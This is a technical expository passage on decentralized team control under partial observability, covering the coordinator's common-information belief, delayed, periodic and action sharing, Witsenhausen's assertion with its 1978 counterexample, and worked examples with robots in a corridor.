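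We can compare the two systems by fixing the outcome of every chance event, meaning the starting state and all the noise. The agents then make the same first observations in both systems, so they take the same first actions. These lead to the same second state and the same memories, and therefore the same second observations, and so on to the end. For every outcome of chance, both systems give the same total reward, so their expected rewards are equal.

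The fifth stage converts the coordinator's solution into strategies for the agents. Each agent computes the belief $\Pi_t$ from the common information, looks up its own prescription in $\gamma_t^*(\Pi_t)$, the best set of prescriptions for that belief, and applies it to $p_t^i$. These strategies are team-optimal because any better set would also give the coordinator a better plan.

### Two steps in the corridor

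The two robots now have two steps and no radio. If they reach step 2, their only common information is that neither door has opened. The table compares two plans for step 1. In one, both robots wait whatever they hear. In the other, each pushes the door its reading indicates. For each plan, the table shows what the coordinator believes at step 2 about the first readings, for the cases where the crate is on the left. The cases where it is on the right are a mirror image.

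| Robot 1 first heard | Robot 2 first heard | Belief if both waited | Belief if both pushed the door they heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.32 | 0 |
| left | right | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| right | left | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| right | right | 0.02 | 0 |

If both robots waited, the closed doors carry no information. If both pushed, the closed doors show that the robots pushed different doors, so their readings must have differed. The common information is the same in both columns and only the prescriptions differ, so $\Pi_t$ has to depend on the earlier prescriptions as well as on $c_t$.

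Working backwards, the coordinator first considers step 2, when each robot has two readings if both waited. A robot whose readings match should push the door they indicate. Robot 1 should push left if its readings conflict, and robot 2 should push right if its readings conflict. This plan earns 5.11 on average. If both robots pushed left after conflicting readings, they would open the wrong door together more often and average only 4.81. Although the robots are identical, the coordinator does best by giving them different prescriptions.

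After a failed push, the two robots' first readings cancel out. Each robot should then push the door indicated by its second reading, which earns 4.96.

At step 1, waiting loses 1 and leads to the 5.11, for a total of 4.11. Pushing earns 4.96 at once. If the push fails, which happens with probability 0.32, the robots get another attempt worth 4.96, which brings the expected total to 6.55. No other pair of first-step prescriptions does better, so the robots should push immediately.

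### How much an agent needs to know

The theorem has a consequence for what the agents need to keep track of. There is a team-optimal set of strategies of the form

$$a_t^i = g_t^i(p_t^i, \Pi_t),$$

so an agent needs its private information and the common-information belief, but not the whole common history. Nayyar and colleagues call this a *structural result*, because it describes the form of a good strategy before anyone has computed one.

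Suppose the robots have their radio again and wait during steps 1 and 2. By step 3 they have exchanged four readings, which can form 16 sequences. The belief about the crate depends only on how many of the four were "left", so it takes one of five values. If they wait for ten steps, the exchanged readings can form about a million sequences but lead to only 21 beliefs. In some problems, though, almost every common history produces its own belief, so the coordinator still has nearly as many cases to solve as there are histories.

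The belief itself can also be smaller. An agent's current observation depends only on the present state and fresh noise, so

$$P(s, m, o \mid c_t) = P(s, m \mid c_t) \prod_i P(o^i \mid s).$$

The coordinator can therefore leave the current observations out of $\Pi_t$ and compute their probabilities from the model when needed. At step 3 in the corridor, this replaces eight probabilities, one for each combination of the crate's location and the two new readings, with the single probability that the crate is on the left. The prescriptions stay the same size because each robot must still respond to its new reading.

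The theorem extends to tasks that never end, if later rewards count for less. Let $\beta$ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\beta^{t-1}$. Suppose the model's rules and the sets of possible states, observations, actions and memories do not change over time. Then a single function solves every step:

$$V(\pi) = \max_\gamma\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t, \gamma(p_t)) + \beta\, V\big(\eta(\pi, \gamma, z_{t+1})\big) \mid \Pi_t = \pi\right].$$

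An agent can then use the same rule $a_t^i = g^i(p_t^i, \Pi_t)$ at every step, although the belief $\Pi_t$ keeps changing. This version excludes agents whose local memory grows without limit, such as agents that share only their actions and keep all their observations.

If an agent can ignore part of its private information, the belief shrinks further. Nayyar and colleagues give an example in which an encoder observes a source that produces a new symbol at every step, each depending randomly on the one before. The encoder sends a signal over a noisy channel to a decoder, which must guess the current symbol immediately. The encoder also learns what the decoder received.

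The received signals are common information. The decoder has no private information, while the encoder knows every symbol so far. A person-by-person argument shows that the encoder needs only the current symbol and the received signals, whatever the decoder does. The coordinator's belief then covers only the current symbol. Its prescription for the encoder maps each possible symbol to a signal, and its prescription for the decoder is a guess. The control theorists Walrand and Varaiya had already found an equivalent solution in 1983, using a method specific to this problem.

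In a system like this, a real agent can act as the coordinator. *Jointly Optimal Policies for Remote Estimation of Autoregressive Markov Processes* (2025) studies a sensor that reports to a distant estimator. The estimator knows only the information that the two share, so the paper solves the coordinator's problem from the estimator's point of view.

### Comparison with the older approaches

The person-by-person approach cannot produce this structural result because it optimizes one agent's strategy while the other agents follow arbitrary strategies, which may use parts of the common history that $\Pi_t$ leaves out.

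Suppose that at step 3 robot 2 pushes the door indicated by the first reading robot 1 sent. Robot 2 has sent "left, right". It will push left if robot 1 also sent "left, right", and right if robot 1 sent "right, left". In both cases the common information gives the crate an even chance of being on either side. Robot 1 now hears "left", which raises its own belief that the crate is on the left to 0.8. In the first case it should push left, for an expected reward of 4 at this step. In the second, pushing right with robot 2 would lose 14 on average, while any other action would make the push fail and lose only 2, so robot 1 should let it fail. Robot 1's best action therefore depends on the order of the old readings, even though that order contains no information about the crate.

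The coordinator avoids the problem by choosing for both robots together. If neither robot uses the order of the readings, neither has any reason to keep track of it.

The designer's approach also finds team-optimal strategies, but the designer's rules must cover every possible common history. With the radio, each robot had nearly two quadrillion possible rules at step 3. The coordinator chooses from nine prescriptions per robot, or 81 pairs, for each of five beliefs, for a total of 405 comparisons.

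*Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming* (Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi, 2026) criticises the coordinator's programme for lacking two properties of the single-agent one. The coordinator maximises over functions, whereas a single agent maximises over actions, and the coordinator's belief depends on the agents' earlier strategies as well as their earlier actions. Both points are correct, but Garrido-Merchán argues that some such drawback is unavoidable because Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No efficient method can turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of similar size unless several complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same.

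Charalambous and colleagues propose a separate dynamic programme for each agent when agents share their data after a delay. Each agent maximises over its own actions while the others keep to their optimal strategies. The agent uses two beliefs, one based on everything it knows and one based only on the common information. This restores the maximisation over actions, but the programmes test only for person-by-person optimality, which can fall far short of the team optimum. The formula for updating the belief based on everything an agent knows also still contains the other agents' strategies.

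According to Nayyar and colleagues, the dynamic programme still works if the agents share nothing, although $\Pi_t$ then no longer depends on any data. Charalambous and colleagues' further claim that the coordinator's approach fails in this case is therefore too strong.

### What happens when the conditions fail

The proof relies on the shared memory keeping everything agents post. Suppose the robots wait for four steps, hearing "left" four times between them in steps 1 and 2 and "right" four times in steps 3 and 4. With the radio's full log, the evidence balances, and the chance at step 5 that the crate is on the left is 0.5. If the log held only the latest exchange, that chance would appear to be about 0.004.

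Bayes' rule cannot repair this, because the update starts from the previous belief and the robots no longer have the data to compute that belief. Nayyar and colleagues conclude that neither the structural result nor the dynamic programme would then hold. The theorem does suggest that the robots can safely delete the log as long as both store the current value of $\Pi_t$, because this belief contains everything in the log that matters for later decisions.

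Mahajan and Mannan define common information so that data some agent will later lose are private from the start. The coordinator's memory therefore never shrinks, but the prescriptions must cover more cases.

Second, an agent's local memory must not depend on the shared memory. Suppose robot 1 keeps its newest reading only if it differs from the first reading in the log. Two logs can lead to the same $\Pi_t$ but begin with different readings. What robot 1 remembers at the next step then depends on which log it has, which $x_t$ does not record, so the probabilities in the second stage of the proof are no longer functions of $x_t$ and $\gamma_t$ alone.

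The coordinator could restore the POMDP by adding the whole shared memory to its hidden state. Nayyar and colleagues regard this as a last resort because the set of possible states would then grow at every step, which would increase the computation and make it difficult to extend the method to tasks that never end.

### When the agents share everything

If the agents make only common observations, they have no private information, so each prescription is a single action and the coordinator chooses a joint action. The common-information belief becomes $P(s_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$, where every agent observes each $o_k$. The dynamic programme is then the same as for a POMDP in which one agent chooses every agent's action. The designer's approach does not simplify in this way, because it must use $P(s_t, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$, a distribution over the state and every possible sequence of observations.

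In the two-step corridor, suppose each robot hears both microphones. If the first two readings match, which happens with probability 0.68, the robots should push the indicated door, for an expected reward of about 8.24. If the readings differ, the robots should wait and take two more, for a total expected reward of 4.28. The overall expected reward is 6.97, compared with 6.55 for robots that share only the knowledge of whether a door has opened.

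The gain of 0.42 has two sources. Robots that hear both microphones know when their readings differ, so they can wait and lose 1 instead of making a failed push and losing 2. They can also wait if their readings differ again at step 2.

### Random choices and shared coins

All the strategies so far are deterministic. Randomising would not help a team that only wants to maximise its expected reward, for the same reason that a coin toss could not help in the one-step problem. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) finds that deterministic strategies are also optimal in a more general setting.

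This changes if the team must also keep some other quantity within a limit. Suppose two robots can each lift or rest. They earn 10 if both lift, lose 10 if only one lifts and earn nothing if both rest. To save power, the expected number of robots lifting must not exceed 1. The best deterministic plan is for both to rest. If the robots toss separate coins and lift with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, their expected reward is $30 q_1 q_2 - 10(q_1 + q_2)$, which is never above 0 when $q_1 + q_2 \leq 1$. But if they share one fair coin and both lift on heads and rest on tails, they earn 5 on average and stay within the limit.

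*On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) analyses such choices in teams that act over many steps. It compares strategies by their *occupation measures*, which record the probability of every joint history and joint action at each step. Two strategies with the same occupation measure give the same expected total reward and the same expected total of any quantity subject to a limit, so a team can use either one.

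If the agents randomise independently, the set of occupation measures they can achieve is generally not convex, so a mixture of two achievable measures may not be achievable. The lifting robots can achieve "both lift" and "both rest", but they cannot achieve an even mixture of the two with separate coins. This interferes with a standard way of handling limits, which is to subtract a penalty for using the limited quantity and then solve an ordinary problem without the limit. With a penalty of 5 for each robot that lifts, both lifting and both resting score 0. Adding back the penalty for the one lift that the limit allows gives 5. The robots can reach 5 with a shared coin, but they can reach only 0 with separate coins.

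A coordinator can supply the shared coin by drawing the agents' prescriptions jointly at random. Khan and Subramanian prove that, with finitely many possible observations, a coordinator that randomises afresh at every step can achieve the same occupation measures as a team that draws one complete set of deterministic strategies before it starts. The earlier equivalence covered only deterministic strategies, and their argument also gives a new proof of it. One of the lifting robots can therefore draw a set of strategies in advance and tell the other, and neither needs more randomness while acting.

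## Observations shared after a delay

Agents that exchange data over a network usually receive it late. In *delayed sharing*, each agent learns everything the others saw and did, but only $k$ steps after it happened. The team could act as a single agent if there were no delay, and the agents would share nothing if the delay were longer than the task. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed this information structure in 1971. *Separation result for delayed sharing information structures* (Mahajan, 2011) lists uses of the one-step case in power systems, queueing, communication networks and economics.

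### What is common and what is still private

Write $o_{1:t}$ for the observations $o_1, \ldots, o_t$ of all the agents, and likewise for actions. With a delay of $k$ steps,

$$c_t = \{o_{1:t-k},\; a_{1:t-k}\}, \qquad p_t^i = \{o_{t-k+1:t}^i,\; a_{t-k+1:t-1}^i\}.$$

After acting at step $t$, each agent posts its oldest private observation and the action it took in the same step as that observation. Its private information therefore never exceeds $k$ observations and $k-1$ actions, while the common information $c_t$ keeps growing. During the first $k$ steps, $c_t$ is empty.

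| Delay | Common information $c_t$ | Private information $p_t^i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $o_{1:t-1},\; a_{1:t-1}$ | $o_t^i$ |
| 2 | $o_{1:t-2},\; a_{1:t-2}$ | $o_{t-1}^i,\; o_t^i,\; a_{t-1}^i$ |
| 3 | $o_{1:t-3},\; a_{1:t-3}$ | $o_{t-2}^i,\; o_{t-1}^i,\; o_t^i,\; a_{t-2}^i,\; a_{t-1}^i$ |

If observations and actions are binary, the private information can take 2, 8 or 32 values. A prescription assigns one of two actions to each value, so an agent has $2^2 = 4$, $2^8 = 256$ or $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) prescriptions.

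Most of these differ only in cases that cannot occur. Take a delay of two. The agent chose its previous action by the rule

$$a_{t-1}^i = \gamma_{t-1}^i(o_{t-2}^i, o_{t-1}^i, a_{t-2}^i).$$

By step $t$, $o_{t-2}^i$ and $a_{t-2}^i$ are common information, and every agent can work out the earlier prescription $\gamma_{t-1}^i$. Of its inputs, only $o_{t-1}^i$ is still unknown to the other agents. With the known inputs filled in, the prescription maps $o_{t-1}^i$ to $a_{t-1}^i$, so the agent can recompute its action from its observation and doesn't need to store it. Only four of the eight private values are then possible, and the 256 prescriptions fall into 16 groups. Prescriptions in the same group always produce the same action. With a delay of three, the agent recomputes its two private actions, oldest first.

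| Delay | Private values | Prescriptions | Private values that can occur | Prescriptions that differ on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 8 | 256 |

This reduction loses nothing if the agents use deterministic strategies, but an agent that randomises has to remember its past actions. Even after the reduction, the number of prescriptions squares with every extra step of delay and reaches 4.3 billion again at a delay of five.

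### Witsenhausen's assertion

The other difficulty is the growing common history. Witsenhausen asserted, without a proof, that the agents can replace it with

$$b_t(s) = P(s_{t-k+1} = s \mid c_t),$$

the belief about the state that the last shared actions produced. This is the most recent state for which all the earlier observations and actions are common information. There is a team-optimal set of strategies, he claimed, in which each agent uses only $p_t^i$ and $b_t$.

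The claim is attractive because $b_t$ does not depend on anyone's strategy. The shared data include the actions themselves, so it doesn't matter how the agents chose them. If the claim were true, estimating the state would be a separate task from choosing strategies, as it is for a single agent.

In 1978 the control theorists Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand proved the assertion for a delay of one. In that case $b_t$ is the belief about the current state, before anyone has shared the current observations. At the next step everyone learns $o_t$ and $a_t$, and the update is

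$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\sum_s b_t(s) \prod_i P(o_t^i \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_t)}{\sum_{s} b_t(s) \prod_i P(o_t^i \mid s)}.$$

The belief $b_t$ involves no prescriptions. The common-information belief $\Pi_t$ adds only the current observations, whose probabilities follow from $b_t$ and the model, so each belief determines the other. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis use this correspondence in *A Structural Result for Delayed Sharing Information Structures* to show that the coordinator's solution agrees with Witsenhausen's assertion when the delay is one. The coordinator must still choose functions, because each agent has a current observation that the others lack.

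Suppose the two robots in the corridor have two steps and a radio with a one-step delay. If they wait at step 1, they know both first readings at step 2. If those readings agree, both robots should push the indicated door whatever their new readings are, which earns 8.24. If the first readings differ, each robot should push the door its new reading indicates, which earns 4.96. Waiting is therefore worth −1 + 0.68 × 8.24 + 0.32 × 4.96, or about 6.19, compared with 4.11 without the radio.

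The robots should still push at once, which earns them the same 6.55 they could earn without a radio. If that first push fails, the robots already know from the closed doors that their readings differed, so the radio adds nothing useful.

### The 1978 counterexample

Varaiya and Walrand refuted the assertion for delays longer than one, using a problem with three steps and a delay of two. An instrument has an error $e_1 + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5.

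1. At step 1, agent 1 sees $e_1$ and agent 2 sees $e_2$.
2. At step 2, the hidden state contains only the sum $e_1 + e_2$. Agent 1 sees the sum and agent 2 sees nothing new. Agent 2 applies a correction $u$.
3. At step 3, both agents receive the step-1 observations, so both know $e_1$ and $e_2$. Agent 1 applies a second correction $v$ without having seen $u$.

The team's reward is

$$-(e_1 + e_2 - u - v)^2 - v^2.$$

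It loses the square of the remaining error and the square of agent 1's correction, while agent 2's correction is free.

Agent 1 has not seen $u$, but it knows agent 2's strategy and now knows $e_2$, so it can compute $u$. Its best correction is half of the remaining error, $v = (e_1 + e_2 - u)/2$, which gives a reward of $-(e_1 + e_2 - u)^2/2$. Agent 2 should therefore set $u$ to the best estimate of the total error given $e_2$ alone, which is $1.5e_2$. The remaining error then has variance 0.75, so the expected reward is −0.375.

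Now suppose agent 1 replaces the common history with Witsenhausen's belief. At step 3 that belief concerns the state at step 2, which is the sum. Agent 1's private observations also contain only the sum, so agent 1 can no longer distinguish $e_1 = 2, e_2 = 0$ from $e_1 = 0, e_2 = 2$. In the first case agent 2 has corrected by 0, and agent 1 should correct by 1. In the second case agent 2 has corrected by 3, and agent 1 should correct by −0.5. But agent 1 has to make the same correction in both cases.

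Even if the agents adapt their strategies to this restriction, they cannot recover all the reward they lose to it. Because the reward is quadratic and the errors are normal, the best strategies of the restricted form are linear. They are $u = 1.2e_2$ and $v = 0.2(e_1 + e_2)$, with an expected reward of −0.6.

Witsenhausen's belief contains all the information that the old observations give about the old state, but not what they show about the other agent's behaviour since then. Once agent 1 knows the sum, $e_2$ provides no more information about the original error, but agent 1 still needs $e_2$ to work out $u$.

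The result still affects research on other methods. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) notes that static team theory, which deals with one-step problems, has worked for delays of one step, but describes longer delays as a continuing challenge, largely because of this counterexample.

### Two valid replacements

A year after the refutation, Kurtaran proposed another form for longer delays. Each agent would use its recent private observations and a joint belief about the old state and the actions that the agents had not yet shared. He proved that this works at the last step and cited an existing dynamic programming argument for the earlier steps.

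In *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011) found a gap in that argument. The argument requires the agents to compute the next belief from only the previous belief and the newly shared data, but when the three researchers wrote out the calculation, it also needed other data. They could neither repair the proof nor find a counterexample.

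They proved two results of their own, both using a coordinator. In the first, there are team-optimal strategies of the form

$$a_t^i = g_t^i\big(p_t^i,\; P(s_t, p_t \mid c_t)\big).$$

This is the coordinator theorem applied to delayed sharing. The belief $\Pi_t$ depends on recent prescriptions because it covers actions the agents have not yet shared.

The second result keeps Witsenhausen's belief and adds what it lacks:

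$$a_t^i = g_t^i(p_t^i,\; b_t,\; r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ contains every agent's prescriptions from the last $k-1$ steps, after substituting all the data that have since become common. With a delay of two, $r_t^i$ is the function from $o_{t-1}^i$ to $a_{t-1}^i$, which agent $i$ can use to recompute its last action. The other agents also know this function, but they do not yet know $o_{t-1}^i$.

To see why $b_t$ and $r_t$ are enough when the delay is two, start from the old state, allow for each possible set of observations, and use $r_t$ to find the actions that would have followed:

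$$P(s_t = s',\; o_{t-1} = o \mid c_t) = \sum_s b_t(s) \prod_i P(o^i \mid s)\, P\big(s' \mid s, r_t(o)\big).$$

This is the belief the coordinator needs about the current state and the older private observations. With a delay of one, every past action is common, so $r_t$ is empty and only Witsenhausen's form remains. In the 1978 example, agent 2's part of $r_3$ is the constant $1.5e_2$, which is the number agent 1 was missing.

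The second form can be much more compact. For two agents with a delay of two and binary states, observations and actions, the belief in the first result assigns probabilities to 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 combinations. The second result needs one probability for the old state and one of 16 possible pairs of functions.

It also limits how long a strategy affects the agents' beliefs. Given the shared data, the pair $(b_t, r_t)$ depends on the prescriptions of only the last $k-1$ steps. Once every agent has the data used to choose an action, how the agents chose it no longer affects their beliefs. Nayyar and colleagues call this *delayed separation*.

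The second result becomes simpler still if each agent controls one part of a system and sees the state of that part exactly. After the delay, every agent knows the full state $s_{t-k}$. The belief $b_t$ then depends only on that state and the actions taken in it, so the agents can drop the rest of the shared history.

### Sharing at intervals

In *periodic sharing*, the agents exchange everything every $k$ steps and nothing in between, like the robots whose radio worked after every second step. After the $m$th exchange and until the next one,

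$$c_t = \{o_{1:mk},\; a_{1:mk}\}, \qquad p_t^i = \{o_{mk+1:t}^i,\; a_{mk+1:t-1}^i\}.$$

When agents share observations periodically, each agent's private information grows between exchanges and shrinks after each one. With binary data and an exchange every three steps, an agent that recomputes its own actions has 4 possible prescriptions, then 16, then 256, then 4 again. With a constant delay of three steps, it has 256 at every step from the third onwards. The coordinator therefore has fewer prescriptions to search under periodic sharing, and no observation takes longer to arrive than under the constant delay.

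An earlier dynamic programme for periodic sharing chose all the prescriptions up to the next exchange at once. In this example, that means 4 × 16 × 256 = 16,384 plans per agent, or about 268 million pairs for two agents. Nayyar and colleagues choose the prescriptions one step at a time, so the coordinator compares at most 65,536 pairs for any one belief. Their model also lets the delay differ between agents, for instance if one has a faster transmitter.

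### The objection to choosing functions

Charalambous and colleagues accept that the common history needs a summary, but they reject using the coordinator to find one. They object mainly that the coordinator compares functions instead of actions and that its belief depends on earlier strategies. With two agents, binary data and a delay of three, the coordinator compares 65,536 pairs of functions for each belief, even after the agents recompute their own actions, whereas a single agent would compare two actions.

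They also argue that the coordinator's equation leaves much of the problem unsolved. In the classic one-step-delay problem with linear dynamics, quadratic rewards and normal noise, the dynamic programme left a second decentralised problem, in which each agent had to decide how to use its current observation. Researchers solved that problem with person-by-person methods.

Their remaining objection is that the coordinator has nothing to condition on if the agents share nothing. In the 1978 example, $c_t$ is empty at step 2, but the coordinator can still prescribe $u = 1.5e_2$ because it needs only the probabilities in the model.

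Nayyar and colleagues themselves pointed out that each step of their method optimises over functions, so the disagreement is about whether another method can avoid this and still solve the team problem.

### One value function for each agent

The alternative that Charalambous and colleagues propose gives every agent its own value function. Let the superscript $-i$ stand for all agents except $i$, and suppose those agents keep to their optimal strategies $g^{-i}$. Agent $i$'s value function then satisfies

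$$V_t^i(c_t, p_t^i) = \max_{a^i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t, a^i, a_t^{-i}) + V_{t+1}^i(c_{t+1}, p_{t+1}^i) \,\middle|\, c_t, p_t^i, a^i\right],$$

where $a_t^{-i} = g_t^{-i}(c_t, p_t^{-i})$. To calculate the expectation, the agent uses a *private belief* about the current state and the other agents' private information:

$$\Xi_t^i(s, p^{-i}) = P(s_t = s,\; p_t^{-i} = p^{-i} \mid c_t, p_t^i).$$

Given the others' strategies, this belief, like a single agent's, depends on agent $i$'s own past actions but not on the strategy that produced them.

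The agent still needs $c_t$ to predict how the others will act. Because $c_t$ keeps growing, Charalambous and colleagues replace it with a second belief, which all the agents can compute from the common information. In one version this is the belief about an old state, which Witsenhausen also used, and in the other it is the coordinator's $\Pi_t$. Strategies that depend on the shared data only through these beliefs are called *separated*.

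With binary data and a delay of three, each agent has eight possible private values after recomputing its actions, and it compares two actions for each. That takes 16 evaluations for each common history, while the coordinator compares 65,536 pairs. This count applies only when the other agent's strategy is already known. Solving the full problem still requires finding strategies that satisfy all the agents' equations together.

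Even then the result may be poor, because the equations characterise person-by-person optimality. For the two agents who can get stuck earning 2 when 6 is available, both equations are satisfied when they earn 2. The coordinator compares all four pairs of actions and finds the pair that earns 6.

### The two beliefs and the counterexample

The 1978 counterexample does not contradict the new method. At step 3, agent 1's private belief covers the current state and agent 2's private information, which includes the correction $u$. Agent 1 knows $e_2$ and agent 2's strategy, so this belief assigns probability 1 to the correct value of $u$. The private belief thus includes the information about $u$ that is missing from Witsenhausen's belief, and the optimal strategies are separated.

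The new equations also lead to the team optimum in this example, where it is the only person-by-person optimum. If agent 2 starts with no correction and the agents take turns improving their strategies, agent 2's correction becomes $0.75e_2$, then $1.125e_2$, then $1.3125e_2$, and approaches $1.5e_2$.

The private belief can do this only because it includes the other agent's strategy, so it is independent only of the agent's own.

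Their theorems about separated strategies also assume that a person-by-person optimal set of that form exists. For the version that uses $\Pi_t$, such a set exists by the coordinator theorem when all the variables have finitely many values, because every team-optimal set is also person-by-person optimal.

In the version that uses the belief about an old state, separated strategies can exclude every team optimum. Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 1/2, and two agents share their data after two steps. At step 1, each agent receives a reading that is correct with probability 4/5. At step 2, agent 1 receives another such reading and decides whether to shut the machine down, which earns 100 if the machine is faulty and loses 200 if it is sound. Agent 1 should shut it down only if both its readings indicate a fault.

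At step 3, each agent decides whether to help load the machine. Agent 2 has no new reading and cannot tell whether the machine is running. The team earns 1 if both load a running machine, loses 3 if both load a stopped one, loses 2 if only one agent loads, and earns nothing if neither does. By now both agents know both first readings. This example considers the cases in which those readings differ.

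| Agent 1's first reading | Agent 2's first reading | Belief that the machine is faulty, from the first readings | Chance that agent 1 shut it down | Best joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | faulty | 0.5 | 0 | both load |
| faulty | sound | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither loads |

Suppose agent 1's second reading was "sound", so it left the machine running. In both rows it has the same private information, the same private belief and the same belief about the old state. A separated strategy must therefore choose the same action in both, although agent 2 should load in one and not in the other. The best separated strategies earn 0.42 on average at step 3, and the team optimum earns 0.50. Changing the shutdown rule to pass on more information would lose far more than it could gain.

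The assumption in the theorem still holds in this example. If neither agent ever loads the machine, neither can do better by loading alone, so these strategies are separated and person-by-person optimal. With these strategies, the agents earn nothing at step 3.

Using $\Pi_t$ fixes the problem because it distinguishes a shutdown probability of 0 from one of 0.5. But $\Pi_t$ depends on the strategy agent 1 used at step 2, and the common belief that does not depend on strategies is too coarse. The same tradeoff arose in the original dispute over Witsenhausen's assertion.

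### Why the coordinator chooses functions

Nayyar and colleagues explain the choice of functions as follows. An agent cannot predict another's action exactly, because it lacks the other's private information, but it can know the prescription that turns this information into an action.

Functions matter most when agents use *signalling*, choosing an action partly for what it reveals to the others. What an action reveals depends on the prescription that produced it, including what the agent would have done after a different reading, as with the failed push in the corridor. Mahajan argues that this is why choosing functions makes a dynamic programme possible when agents signal.

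With a delay of one, the agents have no reason to signal their observations through their actions, because those observations are shared at the next step anyway. With a longer delay, an action can change what another agent observes before the observations behind it are shared. Agent 1 may then have a reason to signal, but only if agent 2 responds, and agent 2 has a reason to respond only if agent 1 signals. If each agent improves its strategy while the other's stays fixed, they may never start signalling, whereas the coordinator can change both prescriptions together.

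## Agents that see one another's actions

With delayed sharing, every observation becomes common information in the end. In *action sharing*, which control theorists call control sharing, the agents never share their observations, but each sees what the others did one step later. Two radios on the same channel are an example. Each hears whether the other has transmitted, but not whether the other still has data waiting. The split is

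$$c_t = a_{1:t-1}, \qquad p_t^i = o_{1:t}^i.$$

### Private histories without a limit

Unlike a fixed delay, action sharing does not limit how much private information an agent can accumulate. With binary observations and actions, an agent has $2^t$ possible private histories at step $t$ and $2^{2^t}$ possible prescriptions, which is 16 at step 2, 65,536 at step 4 and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ at step 6. The coordinator theorem still holds for a task of fixed length, but the version for tasks that never end does not apply because $\Pi_t$ must cover every agent's whole sequence of observations.

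If actions are real numbers, the agents can get around this difficulty. Bismut (1973) and Sandell and Athans (1974) let each agent encode its observation in a tiny change to its action. For example, an agent that wants to apply a force of 0.7 and has observed 314 applies 0.7000314 instead. The reward hardly changes, and the other agents can read the observation from the action at the next step, so the problem becomes one of one-step delayed sharing.

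This requires the other agents to see every digit of the action, and a radio that can only transmit or stay silent has no spare digits. For finite sets of actions, Mahajan (2013), in *Optimal Decentralized Control of Coupled Subsystems With Control Sharing*, therefore identifies a class of problems in which agents can discard most of their private information without loss.

### Local states

In Mahajan's model, each agent $i$ has a *local state* $s_t^i$, which it sees exactly. There may also be a shared state $s_t^0$ that all the agents see. They change according to

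$$s_{t+1}^0 = f_t^0(s_t^0, a_t, w_t^0), \qquad s_{t+1}^i = f_t^i(s_t^0, s_t^i, a_t, w_t^i).$$

An agent's next local state can depend on all agents' actions, but not on another agent's local state. The noise terms are independent of one another and over time, and the starting local states are independent given the starting shared state. The reward can depend on all the states and actions together, so the agents still have reason to care about each other's local states.

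The corridor does not meet these conditions, even if the two robots can see each other's actions. Both microphones pick up the same crate, so a robot's old readings are evidence of what the other robot has heard.

### Forgetting old local states

The first of Mahajan's three steps is to show that an agent needs only its current local state and the common information. The proof begins with the probability of a whole history. Leaving out the shared state for brevity, this is

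$$P(s_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}) = \prod_i \left[ P(s_1^i) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} P(a_k^i \mid s_{1:k}^i, c_k)\, P(s_{k+1}^i \mid s_k^i, a_k) \right].$$

Each bracket contains the local states of one agent only, along with actions that everyone has seen. Once $c_t$ fixes those actions, the probability is a product with one factor per agent. The agents' local histories are therefore independent given the common information:

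$$P(s_{1:t} \mid c_t) = \prod_i P(s_{1:t}^i \mid c_t).$$

When the strategies of all agents except $i$ are fixed, agent $i$ has to predict its own next local state and the others' states and actions. Its current local state and the actions are enough to predict the first. For the others' states and actions, its past local states $s_{1:t-1}^i$ add no information to $c_t$. Agent $i$ can therefore forget $s_{1:t-1}^i$ without reducing the team's reward. This is true whatever strategies the others use, so all the agents can do the same at a team optimum.

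This person-by-person argument would not finish the job alone, because the common information still grows.

### One belief for each agent

The second step applies the coordinator theorem to the simplified agents. Agent $i$'s private information is now only $s_t^i$, so its prescription is a function from local states to actions. With binary states and actions, each agent has four possible prescriptions at every step, including step 6. The common-information belief $\Pi_t$ covers only the current states, and the theorem extends to tasks that never end.

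In the third step, Mahajan uses the same independence again to break up this belief. Let $\theta_t^i(s) = P(s_t^i = s \mid c_t)$ be the belief about agent $i$'s local state alone. Then

$$\Pi_t(s^1, \ldots, s^n) = \prod_i \theta_t^i(s^i),$$

with the shared state known to everyone. Each factor has its own version of the usual Bayesian update:

$$\theta_{t+1}^i(s') = \frac{\sum_s \theta_t^i(s)\, \mathbf{1}[\gamma_t^i(s) = a_t^i]\, P(s' \mid s, s_t^0, a_t)}{\sum_s \theta_t^i(s)\, \mathbf{1}[\gamma_t^i(s) = a_t^i]}.$$

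The only prescription the coordinator needs for this is agent $i$'s own.

For $n$ agents with $m$ local states each, a joint belief needs $m^n - 1$ numbers, because its entries must sum to 1. The separate beliefs need $n(m-1)$ numbers in total. For $m = 4$, the sizes are as follows.

| Agents | Numbers in the joint belief | Numbers in the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,023 | 15 |
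| 10 | 1,048,575 | 30 |

The joint belief thus grows exponentially with the number of agents, while the separate beliefs together grow linearly. Mahajan's 2013 paper describes the growth as doubly exponential and exponential, respectively, because it counts the possible beliefs instead of the numbers in each one. If a computer rounds every number to one of ten values, five agents have up to $10^{1023}$ joint beliefs but at most $10^{15}$ combinations of separate ones.

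The search over prescriptions does not shrink in the same way, because the reward may depend on all the agents together and the coordinator still has to choose their prescriptions jointly. If ten agents each have four local states and two actions, each agent has 16 possible prescriptions, which makes about 1.1 trillion combinations.

If an agent gets only noisy observations of its local state, it can replace them with its belief about that state. Mahajan proves that the three steps still work, but each $\theta_t^i$ is then a probability distribution over agent $i$'s possible beliefs, which is a much larger object.

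### Two senders on one channel

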